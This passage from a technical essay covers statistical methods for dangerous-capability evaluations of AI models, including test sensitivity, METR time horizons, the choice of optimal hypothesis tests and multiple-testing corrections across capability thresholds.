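In one set of examples, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and systems become one unit more dangerous per time step. If the tests' sensitivity is constant throughout, they detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps at a sensitivity of 2 and 1.5 steps at a sensitivity of 0.5. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing is about 10% when sensitivity up to that level is 2, and 40% when it is 0.5. Tests just past the threshold therefore need to be very sensitive to protect against a gap higher up.

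Bova and colleagues also reverse the pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.1 below level 6 and strong tests above it. Detection then comes only about one step later than with strong tests everywhere, but the tests give almost no warning beforehand. For a system at level 5, the estimate averages about 1, so a government or company watching those results would have little reason to prepare safeguards. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests of more severe dangers.

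### Whether danger lies on one scale

Bova and colleagues' model ranks every test on a single scale of severity, which could fail if an attack needs several different skills. For example, breaking into a company might require finding a vulnerability and then moving through the network unnoticed. An AI model that passes the hardest vulnerability tests but cannot move through a network would still get a very high danger estimate, because the estimate uses only the highest test passed. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, published by the AI security company Irregular, shows how skills combine. An AI model that can only write targeted phishing messages is irrelevant to the threat of fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, but the risk changes dramatically if it also has basic knowledge of exploitation and movement through networks. Bova and colleagues acknowledge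 that the greatest risks come from combinations of capabilities, and they leave open how to extend their model to several scales.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked whether one scale was enough for the eight safety benchmarks in their study. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then looked for factors, meaning underlying traits that would make several of these abilities rise and fall together. The analysis covered the 134 of 192 models with valid scores on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Three factors also reproduced the correlations between benchmarks much better than one did.

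The researchers call the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were practically uncorrelated. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a third, which rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. An average over all eight benchmarks would therefore mix largely unrelated traits and combine scores that partly cancel out.

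Most of these safety benchmarks measure what a model is willing to do, and their designers meant them to cover different behaviours, so it isn't surprising that one factor was too few. The result is weak evidence about whether biological or cyber capabilities lie on one scale, though it shows how evaluators could find out. Evidence on capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, which rates AI agents by their time horizon, or how long people need for the tasks the agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar trends in several fields but very different levels. METR expects a single system's time horizon to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. One number for general ability would therefore be a poor guide to a model's capability on a particular threat.

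### Selecting tasks for a ranking or for a threshold

Evaluators can also use Fisher information to shorten a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected questions using three quarters of their models and checked the selection on the rest. They built three 25-question tests, one per factor, which together contain less than 2% of the 5,255 questions. These tests recovered the full scores with typical errors of 0.047 for refusal strictness, 0.041 for truthfulness and 0.065 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 questions had errors of 0.062, 0.048 and 0.067, so selection reduced the error noticeably for the first two factors but hardly at all for the third.

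For three individual benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score when a program chose each one based on the model's earlier answers. The errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random questions. With 50 questions, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Careful selection is therefore most useful when a test has to be short, as is usual in capability evaluations with long, expensive tasks. At best, a short test reproduces the full benchmark's score, and the researchers caution that this doesn't make the benchmark a good predictor of safety in use.

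*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shortens six benchmarks, including one on weapons-relevant biology knowledge. The fixed question sets largely preserved the ranking of the models with 80% to 99.8% fewer questions. One of the paper's methods adds up each question's information over all the models in a sample and keeps the questions with the highest totals.

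This is a sensible way to rank models, but it can choose the wrong tasks for testing a threshold. Suppose the sample has 20 models two units below the threshold and 2 models at it. With a = 1.5, a task matched to the weaker group has a total information of 20 × 0.56 + 2 × 0.10 = 11.5, and a task at the threshold has 20 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.56 = 3.2. The method picks the first task, although the second has more than five times as much information at the threshold. To test a threshold, evaluators should rank tasks by their information at that threshold, whatever the abilities of existing models. Spagliardi and colleagues also try taking equal numbers of questions from each quarter of the difficulty range. This is less likely to leave the threshold uncovered, as long as the benchmark has tasks of the right difficulty, but many of the chosen questions will still be far from the threshold.

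Both teams discarded questions on which all or nearly all models got the same result, since such questions can't separate the models in the sample. But when a capability threshold lies above every existing model, evaluators may most need the tasks that every model fails. The failures don't show how far beyond current models these tasks are, so evaluators have to estimate the difficulty some other way.

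### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR estimates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It then fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures, relating the model's chance of success to that human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. In the terms used here, the horizon is the difficulty that equals the model's ability, expressed in minutes or hours.

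The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI rose with human time overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Adding tasks of different lengths in that interval would therefore do little to widen the range of difficulty. Even among tasks close to a model's horizon, there may be few that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

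In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

If a policy put a threshold at that level, five tasks would be a very weak basis for a decision. Suppose all five have their difficulty exactly at the threshold and a = 1.5. A model at the threshold fails all five with probability 0.03 and at least four with probability 0.19, so a clearance test at the 5% level could clear only a model that failed all five. The test would clear a model one unit below the threshold 37% of the time. An alarm test would need five successes out of five and would detect a model one unit above the threshold also 37% of the time. METR runs each task six times, which gives a better estimate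 of how the model does on those five tasks but adds little information about other tasks of the same length.

The many short tasks can't make up for this. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and argues that these add practically nothing to the estimate of its horizon. If all tasks had the same discrimination, each of the 82 would provide 0.98 × 0.02/0.25, or about 8%, of the information of a task at the model's own level, so together they would be as informative as six or seven such tasks. This is probably an overestimate, because a model may fail a trivial task due to a software fault unrelated to its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.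 METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

Adding long tasks reduces uncertainty. When METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest, so the difficulty of the most informative tasks was uncertain.

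Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 METR had updated its measurements with more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Current models all fail a task like this, so it gives little information about them, but it may become informative as models improve. The full title of METR's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

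### Reading a capability level from a success rate

METR measures a model's level at a 50% success rate, but a dangerous capability may matter at much lower rates, because an attacker can try again. Irregular proposes sorting tasks into difficulty levels, running each task several times, and plotting the success rate at each level. Evaluators fix a cut-off beforehand, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that cut-off. If the curve's slope a is 1.5, the 10% level is about 1.5 units higher than the 50% level. Evaluators therefore can't compare results from the two methods unless they know the slope.

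The lower cut-off is more cautious but harder to measure. A task on which the model succeeds 10% of the time provides 36% as much information (0.09/0.25) as one on which it succeeds 50% of the time. If a model's true success rates are 15% at level 4 and 5% at level 5, level 4 is the highest level at which it reaches 10%. With ten trials per level, a single success is enough to meet the 10% cut-off. Evaluators would place the model at level 5 with probability 0.40, below level 4 with probability 0.12, and correctly at level 4 less than half the time. With 50 trials per level, they would place it correctly about 80% of the time.

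Irregular recommends repeated runs but doesn't attach error rates to the resulting level. A developer could add them by testing the success rate at each level against 10%, as in the 50-trial example. It would then report the highest level where it has shown the rate to be above 10% and the lowest where it has shown the rate to be below 10%. The levels in between are undecided, and the fewer there are, the more precise the evaluation was. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. An evaluation takes more work when its cut-off is far from 50% in either direction.

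### Building harder tests early

Companies have tended to make their tests harder only after models passed the old ones. That leads to the zone of ambiguity that Anthropic described, because passing the old tests is not strong evidence of danger. Early tests of biological capability, for example, mostly covered knowledge, and a model that passes them may still be useless in a laboratory. One proposal is to first agree on a test realistic enough that passing it would convince most people that expensive safeguards are needed, and to build that test before any model can pass it.

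The long time it takes to build task sets strengthens this argument. According to one reply to the *bigger boat* post, METR's set of human completion times has taken several researcher-years of work and is still incomplete. A METR employee added that models had apparently partly mastered a set of long tasks while METR and the research group Epoch AI were still developing it. Using its enlarged task set, METR estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that continues, a task set that takes a year to build has to aim at tasks about seven times as long as those today's models can complete. Bova and colleagues add that evaluators who start late have less information about how fast danger is increasing, which makes it harder to choose the right difficulty.

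When a test is built before any model can do its tasks, designers have to judge the difficulty from human performance, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that these judgments will sometimes be far off. Ideas about which attacks are most worrying may also have changed by the time models can do the tasks. Designers can reduce the first problem by spreading the new tasks over several difficulties above the threshold, although this lowers power, as shown earlier. They can then move towards the threshold as results from stronger models come in.

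Evaluators also have reason to keep some of the easier tasks. A very hard task suits an alarm test because a model at the threshold is very unlikely to succeed on it. But nearly every model fails such a task, including those just below the threshold and some above, so failure is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. In the example with a = 1.5, clearing a model one unit below the threshold takes 131 tasks that are two units too hard, but only 29 that are two units too easy. A developer that replaced all its old tasks with very hard ones would improve its chances of proving that a model is dangerous, but would need many more tasks to show that a model is not.

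## When no single test is best

Logistic curves give each task a fixed weight relative to the others, so the weighted score is the best summary of the results at every ability. With other response curves, the relative weights can depend on how far the model is past the threshold. The best test for detecting small crossings may then be poor at detecting large ones.

Suppose evaluators run an alarm test for a cyber threshold with two kinds of task. In task A the model has to exploit one known flaw, and in task B it has to combine several flaws into a complete break-in. These are invented success rates for three abilities:

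| | At the threshold | Slightly above | Far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Task B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

More capable models do better on both tasks. But success on task A rises early and then levels off, while success on task B stays rare until a model is well past the threshold.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test against any one ability ranks results by their likelihood ratio. Changing a failure to a success multiplies that ratio by the odds of success at that ability divided by the odds at the threshold. The logarithm of this factor is the weight of the success.

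A success has weight ln 4 = 1.39 on task A and ln 2.02 = 0.70 on task B when the test is against a model slightly above the threshold. Against a model far above it, the weights are ln 6 = 1.79 and ln 42.4 = 3.75. One success on task A therefore counts as much as about two on task B when the model is slightly above the threshold, and about half of one when it is far above.

With four attempts at tasks of kind A and six at tasks of kind B, the best tests at the 5% level turn out to be simple:

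- Against a model slightly above the threshold, raise the alarm on three or more successes, unless there are exactly three and all are on task B.
- Against a model far above, raise the alarm on two or more successes if at least one is on task B. Without a success on task B, raise it only if the model succeeds on task A all four times.

A model with three successes on task A and none on task B sets off the first alarm but not the second. One success on each task does the opposite. The probabilities of an alarm are:

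| Alarm rule | At the threshold | Slightly above | Far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against a model slightly above | 0.037 | 0.357 | 0.871 |
| Best against a model far above | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.890 |

A uniformly most powerful (UMP) test of this size would have to match the higher power in each column. No test can do this, because each rule is the only one of its size that reaches the highest power against its own target.

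This conflict arises only when evaluators have to weigh one result against another. With a single task, a success favours higher ability whatever the alternative. Lehmann (2006) similarly observes in *On likelihood ratio tests* that when every alternative makes higher values more likely, a uniformly most powerful (UMP) test exists for one observation but not for several.

### Guessing, two-sided questions and unknown difficulty

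Multiple-choice questions have response curves with a floor. If a model that knows nothing picks the right one of four answers a quarter of the time, the curve is

P = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose the threshold is at θ = 0, and a test has easy questions with b = 0 and hard ones with b = 3, all with a = 1.5. Without guessing, easy and hard questions would have equal weight against every alternative. With guessing, the weights against a model at θ = 1 are 1.33 for an easy question and 0.14 for a hard one, because when a model barely past the threshold gets a hard question right, it is usually by luck. Against a model at θ = 4, the weights are 5.78 and 2.90. Three correct answers to hard questions are therefore weaker evidence than one correct answer to an easy question if the model is just past the threshold, but stronger evidence if it is far past.

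Two-sided alternatives cause a more obvious conflict. A developer might compress a model for release and want to know whether its success rate is still 0.10 or has moved in either direction. The 50-trial alarm test can detect a rise to 0.20 but almost never a fall to 0.02, while the clearance test can detect the fall but almost never the rise. Mao notes that for families such as the binomial, a UMP test exists for showing that a parameter lies inside an interval, but in general none exists for showing that it lies outside.

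A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not being tested, such as the difficulty of newly written tasks or the unknown baseline in trials with human participants. Suppose evaluators write 20 new tasks with a = 1.5 and don't know whether their difficulty, b, is 0 or 1. A model at the threshold of θ = 0 succeeds on half the tasks if b = 0 and on 18% if b = 1. A test at the 5% level should therefore raise an alarm at 15 or more successes in the first case and at 8 or more in the second.

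A cutoff of 15 controls false alarms whether the tasks are the easier or the harder ones, but if they are the harder ones, it detects a model one unit past the threshold only 2% of the time. A cutoff of 8 would detect that model 87% of the time, but if the tasks are the easier ones, it would also raise a false alarm for 87% of models at the threshold. A stronger model on harder tasks produces exactly the same data as a weaker model on easier ones, so the evaluators need other evidence about difficulty.

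### The steepest power function at the threshold

One substitute for a UMP test concentrates on abilities just past the threshold. Among all tests of its size, a locally most powerful test has the power function that rises most steeply at the threshold. *Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows that this test rejects when the score is high, where the score is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ability. For independent tasks, the score at the threshold θ₀ is

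S = Σ Pᵢ′(θ₀) × (uᵢ − Pᵢ(θ₀))/[Pᵢ(θ₀)(1 − Pᵢ(θ₀))]

Here uᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and Pᵢ′ is the slope of the task's response curve. For a logistic curve the slope is aP(1 − P), so each success has weight a and the test is the familiar weighted score. If the success rates in the ten-trial example rise in a straight line between the threshold and the level slightly above it, the weights are in the ratio of 0.30/0.16 to 0.01/0.0099, or 1.88 to 1.01. This gives the same rule as the best test against a model slightly above the threshold.

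To use this test, evaluators need to know only the height and slope of each curve at the threshold. They don't have to say how large a crossing they expect, but the test may do badly against larger crossings. *Testing* gives an extreme example with measurements from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces values far from its center. A measurement X contributes 2X/(1 + X²) to the score, which is 1 for X = 1 but only about 0.2 for X = 10. A large shift makes most measurements so large that they contribute almost nothing, so the test's power falls to zero as the shift grows.

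This cannot happen with successes and failures if every response curve rises with ability, because every success then adds to the score and abler models succeed more often. But the test can still use the evidence inefficiently. In the guessing example, it gives the easy question a weight of 1.20 and the hard one 0.064, about a nineteenth as much. The best test against the model at θ = 4 would give the hard question half the weight of the easy one.

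### Best unbiased tests

A test is unbiased if it never rejects a true null hypothesis more often than a false one. A uniformly most powerful unbiased test has the highest power of any unbiased test at every alternative. Unbiasedness excludes the one-sided rules in the compression example, because each almost never rejects when the rate has moved in the direction opposite to the one it tests for.

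For a two-sided question about a success rate, *Testing* shows that the best unbiased test rejects on very low and very high counts. Its two cut-offs must give the chosen size at the null rate and make the power function flat there. With 50 trials, rejecting on 0 or 1 successes or on 11 or more has size 0.043, with power 0.74 at p = 0.02 and 0.42 at p = 0.20. This test is slightly biased, because at p = 0.11 it rejects with probability 0.039, less often than at the null rate. Evaluators would have to randomize the decision at the cut-offs to remove the bias, which seems too small to justify doing so.

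Unbiasedness is more useful for dealing with nuisance parameters. In the example with new tasks, evaluators could also run a reference model that they know to be at the threshold, giving each model its own 20 tasks from the same source. Suppose the new model succeeds 14 times and the reference model 6 times. If the two models were equally able, the probability that the new model would get at least 14 successes, given 20 in total, is 0.013, however difficult the tasks are. If the tasks share one logistic curve, the test that treats the total as fixed is the best unbiased test. It requires a second set of trials and a suitable reference model.

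Requiring a test to be unbiased often doesn't help in choosing between tests. Both rules in the ten-trial example are unbiased, because more capable models are more likely to trigger either one. In other problems, no useful unbiased test exists. In *On the Existence of Unbiased Hypothesis Tests*, McCormack (2025) starts from the fact that, for counts, the power function is a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of trials. An unbiased test that does better than rejecting at random exists only if some polynomial separates the null hypothesis from the alternative, and the lowest degree of such a polynomial is the smallest number of trials that allows such a test. The compression example needs two trials, because the power function must have its lowest point at p = 0.10, which is possible for a parabola but not for the straight line that one trial gives.

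Even when useful unbiased tests exist, there may not be a best one at the chosen size. McCormack's example has three possible results, a, b and c, each with probability 1/3 under the null hypothesis. Their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0 under one alternative, and 3/4, 0 and 1/4 under the other. Rejecting on a is best at size 1/3. At a larger size, a test should also reject on b to detect the first alternative but on c to detect the second, so no test is best against both.

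### Guaranteed power past a stated margin

Unbiasedness gives optimal tests only in restricted classes of problems, so *The Minimax Principle* (Lehmann and Romano, 2022) uses a different criterion. Evaluators divide abilities into three groups: those at or below the threshold, those far enough above it that a missed crossing would be a serious error, and an indifference zone in between. The maximin test has the highest guaranteed power, which is its lowest power over the serious crossings. The indifference zone is essential because no test has much more power than its size just past the threshold. Without the zone, the highest guaranteed power would equal the test's size, and every unbiased test would achieve it.

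In the ten-trial example, suppose the zone ends at the level called "slightly above". The maximin test is then the most powerful test against a model at that level. Its power is 0.357 there and 0.871 far above, so its minimum power is 0.357. Any other test of the same size has lower power slightly above the threshold, and so a lower minimum. The same argument works whenever the best test against the smallest serious crossing has at least as much power against all larger ones. Lehmann and Romano prove that this holds for identical trials with graded scores, provided that a higher score on a trial is always stronger evidence of higher ability. In harder problems, designers have to guess which mixture of abilities is least favourable to the evaluators and then check the guess.

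Designers can also use the guarantee to choose the number of trials, adding more until the minimum power is high enough. A minimum of 0.357 means that ten trials are far too few. But the maximin criterion depends only on the minimum, so it would rate two tests that each had a minimum of 0.357 equally, even if one detected large crossings 60% of the time and the other 99%.

### Weighted averages and the generalised likelihood ratio

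Instead of protecting the minimum, evaluators can give a weight to each ability above the threshold and maximise the weighted average of the power. If the weights wⱼ add up to 1, the best test rejects when

Σ wⱼP(x | θⱼ)/P(x | θ₀)

is large. This follows directly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, because the average power of a test equals its power against a single alternative in which chance picks the ability θⱼ with probability wⱼ.

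With equal weights on the two higher abilities, the ten-trial test raises the alarm on three or more successes, or on two if both are on task B. Its size is 0.037. Its power is 0.357 against a model slightly above the threshold and 0.884 against one far above:

| Power of the test | Slightly above | Far above |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.357 | 0.871 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.357 | 0.884 |

The average-power test comes within 0.6 percentage points of the best possible power for large crossings and loses no power on small ones. This is because two successes on task B with none on task A are strong evidence of a large crossing, and a model at the threshold produces that outcome so rarely that counting it as a crossing adds only 0.0006 to the test's size. The result is less reassuring for abilities given little or no weight in the average, because power there can be very low even when the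 average is high.

A generalised likelihood-ratio test avoids weights. It takes the highest probability of the data under any ability above the threshold and divides it by the highest probability under any ability at or below the threshold. In the ten-trial example, using this method to compare the two higher abilities with the threshold gives the same rule as the equal-weight average. The method is popular because it works with almost any statistical model and usually performs well with a lot of data. With ten trials, evaluators should calculate the test's size exactly, because the standard approximation assumes a large sample.

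Lehmann shows that the generalised test can be worse than ignoring the data. In his setting, a single number between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, and one alternative favours high numbers while its mirror image favours low ones. If the first alternative has density 1.5√x, the generalised test rejects for numbers near 0 or 1. At size 0.05 its power is 0.041, whereas rejecting at random 5% of the time would have power 0.05. A number near 1 is more likely under the first alternative than under the null hypothesis, but much less likely under the second. The generalised test ignores the second because it uses only the larger of the two likelihoods. A test based on their average rejects near the middle and has power 0.053.

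*Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* leaves open whether the two methods ever differ this radically in realistic situations. The danger seems small for capability tests with rising response curves. Lehmann notes that the problem doesn't arise when all the alternatives favour high values, because every reasonable test then rejects when all the observations are high.

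### Small crossings and large ones

A regulator has reason to worry most about models that are only slightly over the threshold if serious harm begins close to it, or if developers test so often that a model is unlikely to get far past it between tests. In these cases the maximin test with a small margin is better than the locally most powerful test, because it guarantees a known power at a stated ability, and a regulator can refuse to rely on the test if that power is too low. The locally most powerful test has a steep power function at the threshold, but this doesn't guarantee any particular power at a given ability above it. It is a reasonable fallback when nobody can estimate the response curves beyond the threshold.

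Large crossings matter more when tests are rare, when a new generation of models may bring a sudden jump, or when harm grows steeply with ability. The average-power test suits a regulator in this position. Suppose q(θ) is the probability of a crossing to ability θ, and H(θ) is the harm if the test misses it. The expected harm from missed crossings is

Σ q(θ) × H(θ) × [1 − power(θ)]

Minimising this is the same as maximising average power with weights proportional to q × H. If a large crossing is a quarter as likely as a small one but does 20 times as much harm, it should get five times the weight.

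The regulator may worry more about a model slightly above the threshold or about one far above it, and how much this should affect the rule depends on the number of trials. For the best rule against each model, the table gives the power against the model slightly above the threshold, followed by the power against the one far above. The sizes are all between 0.036 and 0.043.

| Trials | Best rule for small crossings | Best rule for large crossings |
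|---|---|---|
| 2 on task A, 4 on task B | 0.25, 0.53 | 0.08, 0.76 |
| 4 on task A, 6 on task B | 0.36, 0.87 | 0.16, 0.89 |
| 10 on task A, 10 on task B | 0.66, 0.98 | 0.48, 0.99 |

With six trials, a regulator who fears large crossings has a strong reason to use the rule designed for them, which misses 24% of them, while the rule designed for small crossings misses 47%. With 20 trials, both rules catch nearly all large crossings, and the rule designed for small ones is clearly better overall.

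The rule for large crossings also depends heavily on the estimated success rate for task B, which is hard to get right. Suppose that models at the threshold actually succeed on task B 3% of the time instead of 1%. In the ten-trial test, the rule's false-alarm rate then rises from 3.7% to 10.5%, compared with 5.8% for the maximin test and 6.3% for the equal-weight average. Telling the two success rates apart takes a lot of data, since a model with a 3% rate produces at most one success in 100 trials about 19% of the time. Lehmann and Romano describe a maximin test for distributions that are known only approximately, which sets upper and lower limits on the likelihood ratio so that an unusual result can't count for too much. An evaluator who is unsure about the 1% should limit the weight of task B in a similar way.

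Changing the tasks can improve a test more than changing the rule. A test that makes seventeen attempts at task A and raises an alarm at seven or more successes has size 0.038 and detects 83% of small crossings and 97% of large ones. It detects more of both than any rule for the original ten trials, but it needs seven more trials.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

Someone could object that evaluators who can choose among five criteria will always find one that gives the verdict they want. A strict rule for choosing the test would at least be predictable, whereas "best on average" or "best in the worst case" may seem like a matter of taste.

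Evaluators who don't choose a criterion still end up with a rule that detects some crossings better than others. Counting successes favours small crossings, even though it looks neutral. In the ten-trial example, raising the alarm on three or more successes is almost exactly the best rule against a model slightly above the threshold. But that rule doesn't raise the alarm on two successes on task B, although a model far above the threshold is 14 times as likely to produce that result as one at the threshold. If evaluators state a margin or a set of weights, others can see and dispute this preference.

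People who dispute the weights may still agree on the rule. In the ten-trial example, any weight between about 11% and 96% on the large crossing gives the same average-power test. To justify the rule that is best against large crossings, a regulator would have to consider them about 27 times as important as small ones, after allowing for how likely each is. Longer tests have more possible results, so the rule would change more often as the weights change, but each change would affect fewer of the results. The objection is strongest for very short tests, where reasonable disagreements about the weights make a real difference to power.

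Evaluators who choose a significance level after seeing the results can have a higher type I error rate than the level they report. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an epidemiologist who picks the level to match her result. If she is prepared to reject at any level up to 10%, her true type I error rate is 10%, whatever level she reports. The paper develops tests that allow the level to depend on the data, but these limit the expected loss from false rejections instead of their probability.

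Choosing between rules after seeing the results causes the same trouble. In the ten-trial example, each of the two rules has a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, but an evaluator who raises the alarm when either rule does has a rate of 6.1%. A developer has the opposite incentive. If it can report whichever rule raises no alarm, the chance of detecting a model slightly above the threshold falls from 36% under the maximin test to 14%. The regulator should therefore fix the margin or the weights before the first trial, and require the developer to publish the test's power at several ability levels along with the verdict.

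## Testing several capabilities together

Most developers' policies set thresholds for several capabilities, such as biology, cyber attacks and automated research, and evaluators test a new model against all of them at once. If each of ten tests has a 5% error rate, the overall error rate depends on which conclusion the tests are meant to support. A developer who wants to show that a model is below every threshold can leave each test at 5%. An evaluator who wants to show that a model has crossed at least one threshold usually can't, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

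### Clearing a model on every threshold

In the developer's case, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above at least one threshold. The obvious rule is to run a clearance test at the 5% level for each capability and clear the model only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union of separate claims, one per threshold, and the results that reject it are the intersection of those that reject each claim.

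*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives a short proof that the whole procedure has a size of at most 5%. Suppose the model has crossed the biology threshold. The developer cannot clear the model unless the biology test clears it, and that happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the other nine tests show. The same argument works for any other threshold and doesn't require the tests to be independent. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. He points out that a realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very difficult to build, but testing each one separately is easy. This also helps with capability evaluations, where experts might grade the biology trials while a computer scores the cyber trials.

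The chance of a false clearance is highest when the model is exactly at one threshold and far below all the others. A model exactly at two thresholds passes two independent tests only 0.25% of the time. Evaluators could make the tests less strict by running each at the 22% level (the square root of 5%), which would raise this rate to 5%. But a model at one threshold and far below the other would then pass 22% of the time.

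Drug regulators follow the same logic. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials* summarises guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Under that guidance, a trial that must succeed on both of two outcomes needs no adjustment, though it is more likely to miss a real benefit. If success on either outcome is enough, the company needs a plan for controlling false positives. *CIVeX* (2026), which checks an AI agent's actions before they run, also makes this distinction. It needs no correction because it approves an action only if it looks safe under every candidate causal model, but it would need one if a single favourable model were enough.

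Requiring a model to pass every test lowers power, the chance of clearing a harmless model. If ten independent tests each have a 90% chance of clearing a harmless model, all ten clear it only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.349). For an 80% chance overall, each test needs a power of 0.978. With a threshold of p = 0.10 and a true success rate of 0.02, a single capability needs 61 trials for at least 80% power. With ten such capabilities, 80% power overall requires 103 trials for each, with up to five successes allowed, or 1,030 trials in total. Developers therefore have a reason to test a step that several threats share, since one clearance can then replace several.

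Berger also uses a theorem from Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952) to show that, under certain conditions, the rule is uniformly most powerful among non-randomised tests that never penalise better results. If such a test clears a model, it also clears any model whose scores look safer on every capability. In some problems of this kind, statisticians have found tests of the same size that are more powerful everywhere. By Lehmann's theorem, these tests must sometimes clear one model but block another whose scores look safer on every capability, which a regulator would struggle to defend. Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, describe the standard tests in similar disputes as only "allegedly" inferior.

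### Raising an alarm on any threshold

To show that a model has crossed at least one threshold, an evaluator tests the null hypothesis that it is at or below all of them. If one significant result is enough to reject that hypothesis, the procedure is a union-intersection test, and every additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a model exactly at every threshold produces at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

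The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, so each of ten tests has a size of at most 0.5%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

In the 50-trial alarm test, an alarm at 10 or more successes has size 0.025. Ten such tests would together raise a false alarm for up to 22% of models. To meet the Bonferroni limit, the alarm in each test must be set at 12 or more successes. This reduces each test's power at twice the threshold rate from 0.56 to 0.29, so more real crossings are missed. A regulator who considers a missed crossing much worse than a false alarm could reasonably accept the 22% if an alarm only leads to more testing.

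Evaluators can also leave the tests uncorrected if each alarm leads to a separate response. For example, if a biology alarm triggers only biology safeguards and a cyber alarm triggers only cyber safeguards, no decision depends on whether at least one threshold has been passed. The 40% figure matters when any single alarm would delay the whole release.

Several refinements recover some power. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows each one a size of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51%, which is barely more than Bonferroni allows. Holm's method uses each test's p-value, which in an alarm test is the probability that a model at the threshold would do at least as well as the tested model. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, uses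 this method to control false failures across five dimensions of performance. It also reports a result as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes the threshold.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends plain Bonferroni because it gives valid confidence intervals for every measure and sample sizes that anyone can check, though the paper acknowledges that other corrections are more powerful.

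Simes (1986), in *An improved Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the overall null hypothesis if, for any k, the kth smallest is at most kα/m. With ten tests and α = 0.05, one p-value of 0.005 is enough, as under Bonferroni, but so are two of 0.010 or three of 0.015. Suppose three capabilities have p-values of 0.012, 0.013 and 0.014, and the other seven have large ones. Simes's procedure raises an alarm because the third smallest, 0.014, is below 0.015, while Bonferroni raises none because no p-value is as low as 0.005. For independent tests the size is exactly α, and in Simes's simulations it stayed within α for a variety of correlated tests, but unlike Bonferroni the method has no guarantee under every kind of dependence. An alarm establishes only that the model has crossed at least one threshold, not which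 one.

### When clearance tests need a correction

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing m capabilities at once. Whether a correction is appropriate depends on how the developer uses the results. If the developer tests ten capabilities and releases the model only when all ten tests clear it, the intersection-union argument applies and a correction only reduces statistical power. But the developer might instead publish ten separate findings and remove the safeguards for each capability that passes. If the model were at all ten thresholds and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one wrong finding would be up to 40%. Bonferroni keeps that chance below 5%.

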